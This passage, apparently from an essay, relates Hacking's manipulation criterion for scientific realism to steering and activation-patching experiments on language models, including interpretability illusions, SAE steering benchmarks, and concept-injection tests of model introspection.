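Hacking accepted much of this. In 1989 he discussed gravitational lenses, massive objects such as galaxies whose gravity bends light from a source behind them, so that astronomers may see two or more images of it. He did not think this effect was enough to make him a realist about the lenses. According to Sidzińska, he thought astronomers could do no better than find theories that fit their observations.

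Shapere replied that Hacking had conflated interfering with something and using it. Astronomers now routinely use gravitational lenses, although they can't move them or switch them off. A lens can magnify a galaxy otherwise too faint to see, and the distortion of the images helps astronomers work out how much mass the lens contains, including mass that gives off no light. They rely on a known property to investigate something else, which is what impressed Hacking about electrons.

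That limitation weakens the evidence. Prescott's group could reverse the spins whenever they liked and see whether the difference changed too, while an astronomer has to find different lenses and allow for everything else that differs between them. The astronomer's evidence can still be good, though, because thousands of lenses provide a good deal of variation.

The simplest repair is to treat manipulation as sufficient but not necessary for believing in something, as Nola and Sidzińska both do. Failing the test then doesn't count against believing in it. Hacking's own argument from microscopes suggests the same conclusion, since it supports belief in dense bodies, which nobody had used as tools.

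### What the criterion requires

These objections leave Hacking's central idea standing, but they add conditions that his slogan leaves out. Before concluding from successful use that an entity is real, someone in any field would need to check the following:

1. **The use is aimed at something else.** The entity helps to produce or investigate an effect that is not part of its own definition. Changing the charge on the niobium ball meets this condition. Showing that a supposed entity responds when one tries to change it does not.

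2. **Separate evidence supports the properties relied on.** The designers state these properties beforehand and do not adjust them to fit the result. Scientists need not agree on a full theory of the entity, but they do need to say what it would have to be like to count as that entity.

3. **The effect depends on those properties.** When experimenters remove or reverse a property, the effect disappears or reverses as predicted, as it did with PEGGY II. Otherwise some other part of the procedure may be responsible.

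4. **The use distinguishes the entity from its rivals.** If two descriptions both predict success, the success supports only what they have in common. Choosing between them takes a use that would fail if the rival were correct. This includes rivals that differ only in number or boundaries, such as one beta receptor or several.

5. **The claim does not go beyond the conditions of use.** Success inside a crystal is evidence about what holes do in crystals. It is not evidence that they exist independently or behave the same way elsewhere.

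If something meets the first three conditions, its effect very probably depends on the properties its users named. Only the fourth gives any reason to believe that they have identified the right thing, or that it is one thing. Beta receptors, for example, met the first condition, and arguably the next two, about twenty years before anyone knew how many types there were.

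## How steering can succeed when the direction is not a unit of the model

In a steering experiment, researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output. How much they can learn about a particular unit depends on what else the change disturbed. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gives the conditions a manipulation must meet for its result to show that X causes Y. The manipulation must change X and stop X from depending on its usual causes. Any effect it has on Y must go through X, and it must be statistically independent of anything that affects Y without going through X.

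Steering violates the third condition more often than the others. Suppose a doctor gives patients a new pill for high blood pressure, and the doctor's attention also relaxes them. Their blood pressure falls, but perhaps not because of the drug. A placebo group would show how much the attention alone lowers blood pressure.

Whether steering meets the condition depends on what X is. If X is only the reading along v, steering meets it automatically, even when v is a random direction, because adding αv leaves every reading at right angles to v unchanged. In the more interesting claims, X is something in the model, such as how strongly it represents the Golden Gate Bridge. If v is the merged latent from the earlier example, part San Francisco and part suspension bridges, steering along v changes both, and either change could make the model mention the bridge more.

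An experimenter cannot be sure she has changed only one unit unless she knows what the other units are, which is what she is trying to find out. She can still test for specific other ways the intervention could have produced its effect, as a doctor does with a placebo.

### Almost any direction changes the output

Let y be one of the model's output scores, such as the score for "bridge" as the next token, and let y = F(h), where h is the activation. The gradient J is a row of *d* numbers that describe how fast y changes with each entry of h. For a small push,

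Δy = F(h + αv) − F(h) ≈ αJv.

The first-order effect is zero only if Jv = 0, that is, if v lies in the null space of J. For a single output score, v must be perpendicular to the gradient, and a random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to it. For all the output scores together, J has one row per token, and it may be that no direction satisfies Jv = 0.

We should therefore expect steering to change the output, and the size of the change matters more. For a vector v of length 1, Jv is the length of J times the cosine of the angle between v and J, so the effect is largest when v points along J. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines between a vector and the 4,096 axes add up to 1. A random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so its average squared cosine with any given direction is 1/4,096. Its root-mean-square effect on the score is therefore 1/64 of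 the largest possible effect.

Random directions are therefore a useful baseline, but an easy one to beat. A direction 84 degrees from the best one (a cosine of 0.1) still has more than six times the effect of a typical random direction.

Now suppose that the score depends only on the reading along u, the direction the model really uses, and that the steering vector v has a cosine of 0.5 with u. Then v = 0.5u + 0.87w, where w is at right angles to u. Doubling the strength gives

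2αv = αu + 1.73αw.

Steering this way along w has the same effect on the score as steering along u, but it also pushes the activation 1.73 times as far in a direction that doesn't affect the score. This extra push might affect grammar or other topics, which someone who counts only mentions of the bridge would not notice. In Song and colleagues' comparison of two SAEs, the rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners. Two such latents could both steer well even if at most one of them is close to a direction the model uses.

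The formula holds only for small interventions. Later layers respond non-linearly to larger ones, which creates more ways for steering to produce the expected output even when the direction is not a unit of the model.

### A dormant pathway

Let s be 1 if a text is about a bridge and −1 if it is not. One layer of a model has the activation h = (s, 0). The first coordinate varies with the text, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second affects the output but is zero for every real text. The output is

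y = s + 2h₂,

where the s in this formula reaches the output by a route that bypasses the layer.

An experimenter runs the model on a text that is not about a bridge and patches in values from one that is:

| What she patches | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | −1 |
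| The diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only patching along the diagonal, v, works, and it gives exactly the output for a text about a bridge, which is 1. The readings along v for the two texts are −0.71 and 0.71, so the patch adds 1.41v, which is (1, 1). The readings differ only because of the first coordinate, but half of the patch goes into the second coordinate, where it affects the output. The resulting activation is (0, 1), which no real text produces.

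Ablation would not expose the mistake. Removing the diagonal from (s, 0) leaves (s/2, −s/2), and the output becomes s − s = 0 for both texts, so the model seems to have been relying on the diagonal to distinguish them. A successful ablation of a direction is therefore weaker evidence for the use claim than it looks. Replacing the layer's whole activation is more informative here, because it shows that the layer contributes nothing.

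The example simplifies one from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They call the first coordinate causally disconnected, the second dormant, and the diagonal's apparent meaning an interpretability illusion.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one name as the person giving something to the other. If John is giving something to Mary, the model continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little, since the signal can bypass it through the residual stream.

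They found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. They ran it on the MLP's hidden activation and on the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how far each patch reduced the margin by which GPT-2 scores the correct name above the wrong one. At 100% the average margin is zero, and above that the wrong name tends to score higher.

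| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The ignored part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP results resemble the two-coordinate example. The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 numbers, which its output matrix compresses to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. The direction found by the search has a component of length 0.65 within these dimensions and another of length 0.75 outside them. Removing the first component eliminates most of the direction's effect, and replacing the whole activation makes GPT-2 slightly better at choosing the correct name.

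The direction in the residual stream holds up much better. Some later component can read almost any direction there, so the researchers used a looser sense of "ignored" and removed the part that three important heads can't read. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the one that most shifts those heads' attention between the two names, whereas random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

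Testing on new data did not show that the MLP direction wasn't a unit of the model, even though the test sentences had different names, objects, places and wording. A better warning was that the researchers could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. The search could therefore succeed even if the MLP had learned nothing about names.

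They found the same pattern when they changed facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example by making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They also showed that such patches closely resemble a popular method of editing facts with a small change to an MLP's weights. This may explain an earlier finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

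In the two-coordinate example, patching along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), lowers the output by 2, as much as patching along the first diagonal raises it. So another possible description of the MLP is that both diagonals carry the property and their effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues say they can't conclusively rule this out for a given layer. They think it unlikely, because similar directions should exist in every MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part.

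### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that Makelov and colleagues found facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for an illusion would also reject good directions.

Their counterexample is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit carries x to the output. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), part of which lies in the null space of the output weights. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector has only 20% of the original effect, so the proposed test would classify a genuine direction as an illusion.

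The effect is only 20% because the shortened vector was not rescaled. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full effect. But the test still can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading diagonal, because removing the ignored part of the diagonal and rescaling the rest gives the same vector. Replacing the whole layer would not distinguish them either, because the layer does carry x. These checks can show that a component has no part in a task, as with the MLP in GPT-2, but they are much less useful for choosing between directions in a component that does.

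Wu and colleagues also question the measurements. Patching along the MLP direction reduced GPT-2's preference by 46.7% but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a model can lose about half of its preference without changing its behaviour, as when its probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. GPT-2 was far more confident than that, favouring the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the log-odds lowers this to roughly 6 to 1. The patch therefore has a real effect, though Wu and colleagues are right that it seldom changes the answer.

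Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" in one sentence may only supply the answer "Rome".

The two groups hardly disagree about what happens in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the name signal, they changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, think the dispute is resolved once each side states the purpose of its explanation. If the purpose is to predict and control what the model does under patching, the MLP direction is a modest success. Makelov and colleagues have the better argument about whether the model uses this direction, because replacing the whole MLP activation with one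 from a real input did not shift GPT-2 towards the wrong name.

Later work has moved in this direction. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which Christopher Potts, a signatory of the reply, also co-wrote, treats dormant directions as one case of a wider problem.

### Activations that no input produces

More generally, interventions often put a model into states that no real input would cause. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some single-coordinate patches leave the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the axes. They also find that three common methods produce departures from natural activations: adding a difference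 of means, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and patching along directions found by a version of DAS.

Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the departure δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) = Wh and δ can't affect the rest of the model. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a reading, a patch that makes an already positive reading unusually large doesn't affect them. But whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because a change that leaves the final answer alone may still alter an intermediate layer and mislead someone studying that layer.

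Grant and colleagues use a small network to show how a departure can do harm. The network has three hidden units and classifies an input as A if their total output is above zero. One type of natural A input activates the first unit, and the other type activates the second. No natural input activates the third unit. The steering vector is the difference between the average A activation and the average B activation.

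Adding this vector to one type of B input activates the first unit, as some real A inputs do, and changes the answer to A. Adding it to the other type also changes the answer to A, but only by activating the third unit. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would report complete success, though half of that success came from a pathway that the network never normally uses.

The unusual activity can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the third unit contributes to another answer, C. With a moderate amount of other evidence for C, the network produces C on the steered input but not on a natural A input with the same amount of evidence. A test without that evidence would miss this effect.

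The proposed remedy is to add a penalty during the search for directions. If a patch is meant to produce an activation that represents "bridge" and "past tense", the penalty increases with the patched activation's distance from the average natural activation for texts with both properties. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In artificial data, training with only a version of this penalty reduced the gap between the distributions of patched and natural activations to 0.007 on the study's measure, compared with 0.032 for ordinary training. Accuracy stayed above 99%, and the directions worked better on groups of classes left out of training.

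Grant and colleagues call this a first step and say that a smaller departure doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. Their three-unit network also shows a difficulty with using an average as the target, because an average of natural activations need not be natural itself. The average of the network's two types of A activation activates none of the three units, so the network does not classify it as A.

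Avoiding unnatural activations altogether would also make some questions unanswerable. If sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, as in the example from Joshi and colleagues, an experimenter has to create the missing combinations artificially and then argue that the model is responding to a combination and not just to its strangeness.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

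Even an intervention that avoids all these problems may fit more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or one can check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Both methods always give the same answer, so we can't tell from the network's outputs which one it uses.

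They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR correctly after everything else has been deleted from the network, and found 85. On average, each had about 536 interpretations, meaning consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. They counted a placement as perfect if patching the network's internal values always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

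The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 interpretations and 8 perfect placements. With five, it had about 910,000 interpretations and 3,700 perfect placements. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one interpretation.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if the only difference is one extra neuron. Networks trained on several tasks at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, so a language model that does thousands of things might have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could disappear in large models but say that someone would have to demonstrate this. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished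 handwritten zeros from ones.

Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. To choose between two explanations that have passed every test so far, a researcher needs an intervention for which they predict different results, as pharmacologists did to determine how many beta receptors there were. If she can't find one, she can still claim whatever the two explanations have in common.

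### When the map does the work

Matching an algorithm to a network requires a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Researchers usually restrict this map to rotations of the activation space, so that each variable corresponds to one or more directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction.

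Any algorithm for a task can provably be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task if the map between them is flexible enough and a few further assumptions hold. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from some activation in each layer. The map can then use an activation to identify the input, work out what the algorithm would answer after the intervention, and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. The match therefore depends very little on how the network itself does the task.

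The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on language models of four sizes, using the same task of choosing between two names. They scored each map by how often the model gave the algorithm's predicted answer after a held-out patch. The non-linear maps reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on fully trained models.

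The linear restriction therefore makes a high score in these experiments informative, but it rests on the assumption that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. Most methods for finding units share the linear assumption, so successful linear steering is not an independent test of it. The restriction also does not rule out misleading directions, since those that Makelov and colleagues found in MLPs were linear.

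### Controls

Each of these failures calls for a different check:

| Possible problem | Control | Result that should worry the experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Steering also moves other units | Steer along random directions of the same length, and along the part of v at right angles to each rival direction. Measure unrelated outputs too | The effect disappears without the rival's contribution, or unrelated outputs change as much |
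| The patch uses a dormant pathway | Replace the component's whole activation, remove the part of v that later layers ignore, and repeat the search with random weights in that component | The first two remove the effect, or the search works equally well with random weights |
| The altered activation is unnatural | Compare it with natural activations that have the intended property, look for units that only the intervention activates, and test in varied contexts | New units become active, or the effect changes with the context |
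| Several explanations fit | Search for rivals that score as well, then find an intervention on which they disagree | The rivals remain tied |
| The map does the work | Fit the same kind of map to an untrained network | The untrained network scores nearly as well |

The second control in the first row requires a rival direction to test. In the earlier example, v had a cosine of 0.5 with u. Steering along w, the part of v at right angles to u, would leave the score unchanged, which would show that v affects the score only through u. Without a candidate for u, the experimenter can compare v with random directions but can't learn from that comparison what v overlaps with.

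The choice of tests can also mislead. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats every reported score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions, so changing either set changes the claim. For example, an explanation might pass when each internal value has a 10% chance of being swapped but fail when the chance is 50%. For steering, this means stating the prompts and steering strengths before reporting that a direction "works".

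Experimenters often watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes the usual margin of error too small. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives a 95% margin of ±0.05 after 738 tests if that number was fixed beforehand. Asiaee's simplest method remains valid however often the experimenter checks the results, and gives about ±0.11 after the same number of tests. A more advanced version reached a given level of certainty with 10 to 30 times fewer tests in his experiments. Neither method corrects for a badly chosen intervention. In the two-coordinate example, every patch along the diagonal succeeds, so more tests would only increase the experimenter's confidence in a direction that the model never uses.

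## Steering experiments: measured effects and features used as instruments

The best-known steering experiment was a demonstration with few controls of this kind. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent of Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its maximum on ordinary text. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The version Anthropic opened to the public for a day recommended spending ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Templeton and colleagues also fixed a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the unsteered model answered "Walk" and the steered one answered "Walk across the bridge".

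These examples support the direction claim but provide little evidence about the use claim, because no text produces an activation like that. Templeton and colleagues also didn't report success rates, so a reader can't tell how many of the other latents would have worked as well.

### Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1

Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt tried the same thing on Llama 3.1 8B, a model that anyone can download. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, they used public SAEs for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 latents. They found a coffee latent that fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. It steered the model as its label suggested, but other latents did not. The table gives some of their results. A coefficient of 0 would leave the model unchanged.

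| Label of the latent | Coefficient | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | 2 | The model's "favorite drink" changed from a margarita to coffee |
| Coffee and related terms | −2 | "100% Arabica coffee" became "100% natural" |
| Regret, mourning and sadness | 10 | A cheerful opening about summer turned sorrowful |
| Tennis | 1 | The model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer |
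| Tennis | 2 | It changed to tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | The favourite drink changed to coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 and 8 | It changed to hot tea, with coffee mentioned later |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | The example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin |

Steering sometimes showed that a label was wrong. A latent in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it also fired on "coffin". Ronge and his colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued by writing about a coffin, but with the latent turned down to −20, it used the word "casket" instead. The latent seems to track the letters "coff", and testing it only on sentences about drinks would have missed the error.

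Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between latents. Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee, such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The researchers chose ten words to fit each label and measured how strongly all five latents responded to them. The latent with the matching label responded most in only two of the five cases.

They presented these results as chosen examples, which show that such failures exist and are easy to find, but not how common they are. Some of the odd results may also be noise. They generated each text once, with a fixed random seed, and a small push in almost any direction might have switched the model from baseball to soccer. Pushing equally hard along random directions would have shown how often that happens.

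*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind on multiple-choice questions, with latents steered at one, two and four standard deviations of their usual activity. The effect grew at every step in 51.8% of 8,256 pairings of a selected latent with a question, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen latents that were active on the same kind of input. Three effects in random order would rise at every step only a sixth of the time. Stronger steering therefore tends to have a larger effect, but this is nearly as true of random latents as of selected ones.

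### Comparison with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured steering on a much larger scale. It covered two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. It tested whether each method could detect a concept in text, and whether it could make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

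Another language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A fluent answer about the bridge that doesn't address the question therefore scores zero. For each concept and each steering method, the researchers chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

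The table shows averages over the four layers. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random text containing the concept than to a random text without it.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
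| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen as the best detector | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting easily outperformed steering with latents. This matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but it is less relevant to whether latents are real. Developers train these models to follow prompts, not to respond to latents, so a real latent could still steer a model less effectively than a prompt.

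The lower rows are more relevant to the question. The probe was among the best detectors and nearly the worst at steering. When the researchers used labelled texts to pick the latent that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while steering fell slightly. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's internals, reached 0.914 on detection, so good detection on these texts is very weak evidence about the model.

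### Better latents or better labels

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had used the wrong latents. They proposed choosing a latent by its effect on the output rather than, as is usual, by the text that activates it.

Their method first multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each token, which gives a list of the 20 tokens that the latent most directly promotes. The latent's *input score* is the share of its strongest activating tokens that are on this list. To get its *output score*, they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the latent turned up very high, and measure how probable the highest-ranked token from the list becomes.

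Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the early layers tended to have high input scores, and latents in the late layers high output scores. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fired on the word "primary" (input score 0.82, output score almost zero). Steering with it had no effect at moderate strength and produced "school school school" at high strength. A latent in layer 22 promoted "hair" (input score 0, output score 0.81), and steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

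A latent's activity can be meaningful even if its input score is zero. A latent that helps the model predict "hair" might well fire on the words that usually come just before that word, such as "her long", and those words would not be on its list.

Arad and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-9B on the AxBench concepts and dropped latents with low output scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
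| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents in the new experiment, none dropped | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, and it closes most of the gap to LoRA. But some of the improvement appeared before they dropped any latents, so that part must come from other differences between the experiments. Dropping latents accounts for about 70% of the gain at layer 20 and only about 25% at layer 31. It also makes the task easier, because it removes the concepts whose latents steer badly, while LoRA's average includes every concept.

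*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) attributes poor steering results on AxBench more to the latents' labels than to the latents themselves. AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of latents, so a latent with a wrong description would fail even if it steered perfectly towards something else. The researchers instead labelled latents with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. If a latent fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others, it got the label "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches.

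In several forums, latents with these labels steered about as well as the LoRA reference, but usually less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had also used the output score to choose latents, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. This surprised them, because it means that latents chosen for what they detect also had the matching effect. Forum tags are probably easier to steer towards than AxBench's concepts, since prompting also worked better with them.

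How interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers are only weakly related. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* reports a rank correlation of about 0.30 between the two. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation vanished when the researchers first selected latents for their effect on the model's next-token probabilities.

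Steering with more latents at once can help, but only up to a point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, for every ranking method tested, adding more of the top-ranked latents eventually stopped improving steering because those with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

Some practical results are better than AxBench would suggest. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, sometimes transcribes words from recordings that contain no speech. In *AudioSAE* (2026), steering 100 latents at once reduced the rate of these false transcriptions from 37% to 11%, while the error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Stronger steering made the transcription of real speech much worse. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), steering with SAE latents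 reduced false transcriptions more than steering the activations directly did, in both model sizes tested and on every set of non-speech recordings.

### A good detector that does not steer

The two abilities separate most clearly in experiments on whether a model knows about the person or thing it is asked about. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported that some latents in a small Gemma model distinguished known from unknown entities, and that steering them changed whether the model answered or refused.

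Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (ICML 2026) looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. The best single latent distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a probe and 0.859 for a difference of means. Vicentino calls the latent and the probe statistically indistinguishable, but their intervals (0.73 to 0.90 for the latent and 0.82 to 0.94 for the probe) are wide enough that a real difference is possible.

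If the model used this latent to decide when to refuse, steering the latent should have changed how well refusals matched what the model knew, but it did not.

Vicentino then ablated the top 200 latents, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was between 4 and 8 standard deviations beyond that of ablating 200 random latents, which would usually count as success. However, the ablation had made the model more willing to answer by making it invent things. When another language model checked the answers about known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and right ones had fallen from 8% to none.

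The random control showed that these latents had an effect that others did not, but it could not show what the effect was. Someone who measured only how often the model refused could easily have reported them as latents for recognising what the model knows. The model was also right about "known" entities only 8% of the time to begin with, so it is doubtful how much it knew about them.

### Why reading and steering come apart

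Part of the explanation for probes is geometric. Take the earlier example, in which an activation is h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, with a₁ = (1, 0) for bridges and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for San Francisco. The perfect probe for bridges was w = (1, −0.75). It reads z₁ exactly, because it subtracts whatever San Francisco contributes. But as a steering vector,

w = 1.56a₁ − 0.94a₂.

Adding w to an activation therefore adds 1.56 units of "bridge" and removes 0.94 units of "San Francisco". The correction that makes the probe a good detector also makes it bad for steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Adding a₁ would raise only the bridge content, although a₁ is a worse detector because its reading also rises when a text is about San Francisco.

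This doesn't explain the failures of SAE latents so well, because AxBench used the encoder to detect and the decoder to steer.

Another possibility is that the model holds the same information in many places. Suppose that 50 latents each carry a signal of +1 for known entities and −1 for unknown ones, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model decides whether to refuse based on their average. Each latent alone distinguishes known from unknown entities well, with an AUROC of about 0.92. But moving one latent from −1 to +1 shifts the average by only 0.04, which is 2% of the natural difference between unknown and known entities. Steering that latent would seem to do nothing, even though the model uses it.

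A null result can also mean that the model doesn't use the latent's direction for this behaviour. Steering a single latent cannot distinguish these cases. Moving all 50 latents together could, but Vicentino's result shows that the experimenter would also have to check that the model's behaviour changed in the right way.

Conversely, many different directions can steer a model towards the same behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made steering vectors for Llama 2 from seven kinds of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. If the model has its own direction for the behaviour, at most one of these vectors could match it exactly.

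Even so, across the 36 behaviours Braun studied, steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. He attributes this to some behaviours being close to linear in the model's activations and others not. A single direction approximates the less linear behaviours poorly, whether it is used for reading or for steering.

The two abilities agree even more closely in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), which studies a model that plans a car's path from camera images. The researchers edited the images to turn a green light red, or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which latents changed. Separately, they turned those latents up and measured how much harder the car braked. Latents that responded more to the edits tended to produce more braking. The researchers chose the latents from those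 most responsive to each edit, so the result may not extend to the rest. A tighter connection makes sense here because a driving model has few uses for a red light other than to brake, whereas a language model can mention a bridge, translate its name, or recognise it and talk about something else.

### Latents as instruments

Turning up a coffee latent to see whether the model writes about coffee is an experiment on the latent. Hacking's stronger criterion requires researchers to experiment *with* the latent, using its known properties to help answer a question about something else.

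Few studies fit this description. Two come close, and both use steering to test whether language models can monitor their own internal states. Steering suits this question because the experimenter knows what she put into the model and can compare it with what the model reports.

### Injected concepts

Jack Lindsey calls the technique concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To make a vector for text in capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector in some trials.

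In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. The standard models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

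Lindsey asked the model whether there was an injected thought at all, which the injected concept does not answer by itself. If he had asked what the model was thinking about, a vector for "love" might have produced "I am thinking about love" simply by making the word "love" more likely, which would be ordinary steering. Even with his question, the vector might make the model more inclined to say yes to anything, so one would also want to ask unrelated questions whose correct answer is no.

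Noticing an injection and naming it depend on different properties of the vector. A test of noticing requires only a vector that disturbs the activations in an unusual way. If the vector for capital letters actually represented something else, the model could still notice it, and the noticing result would still hold.

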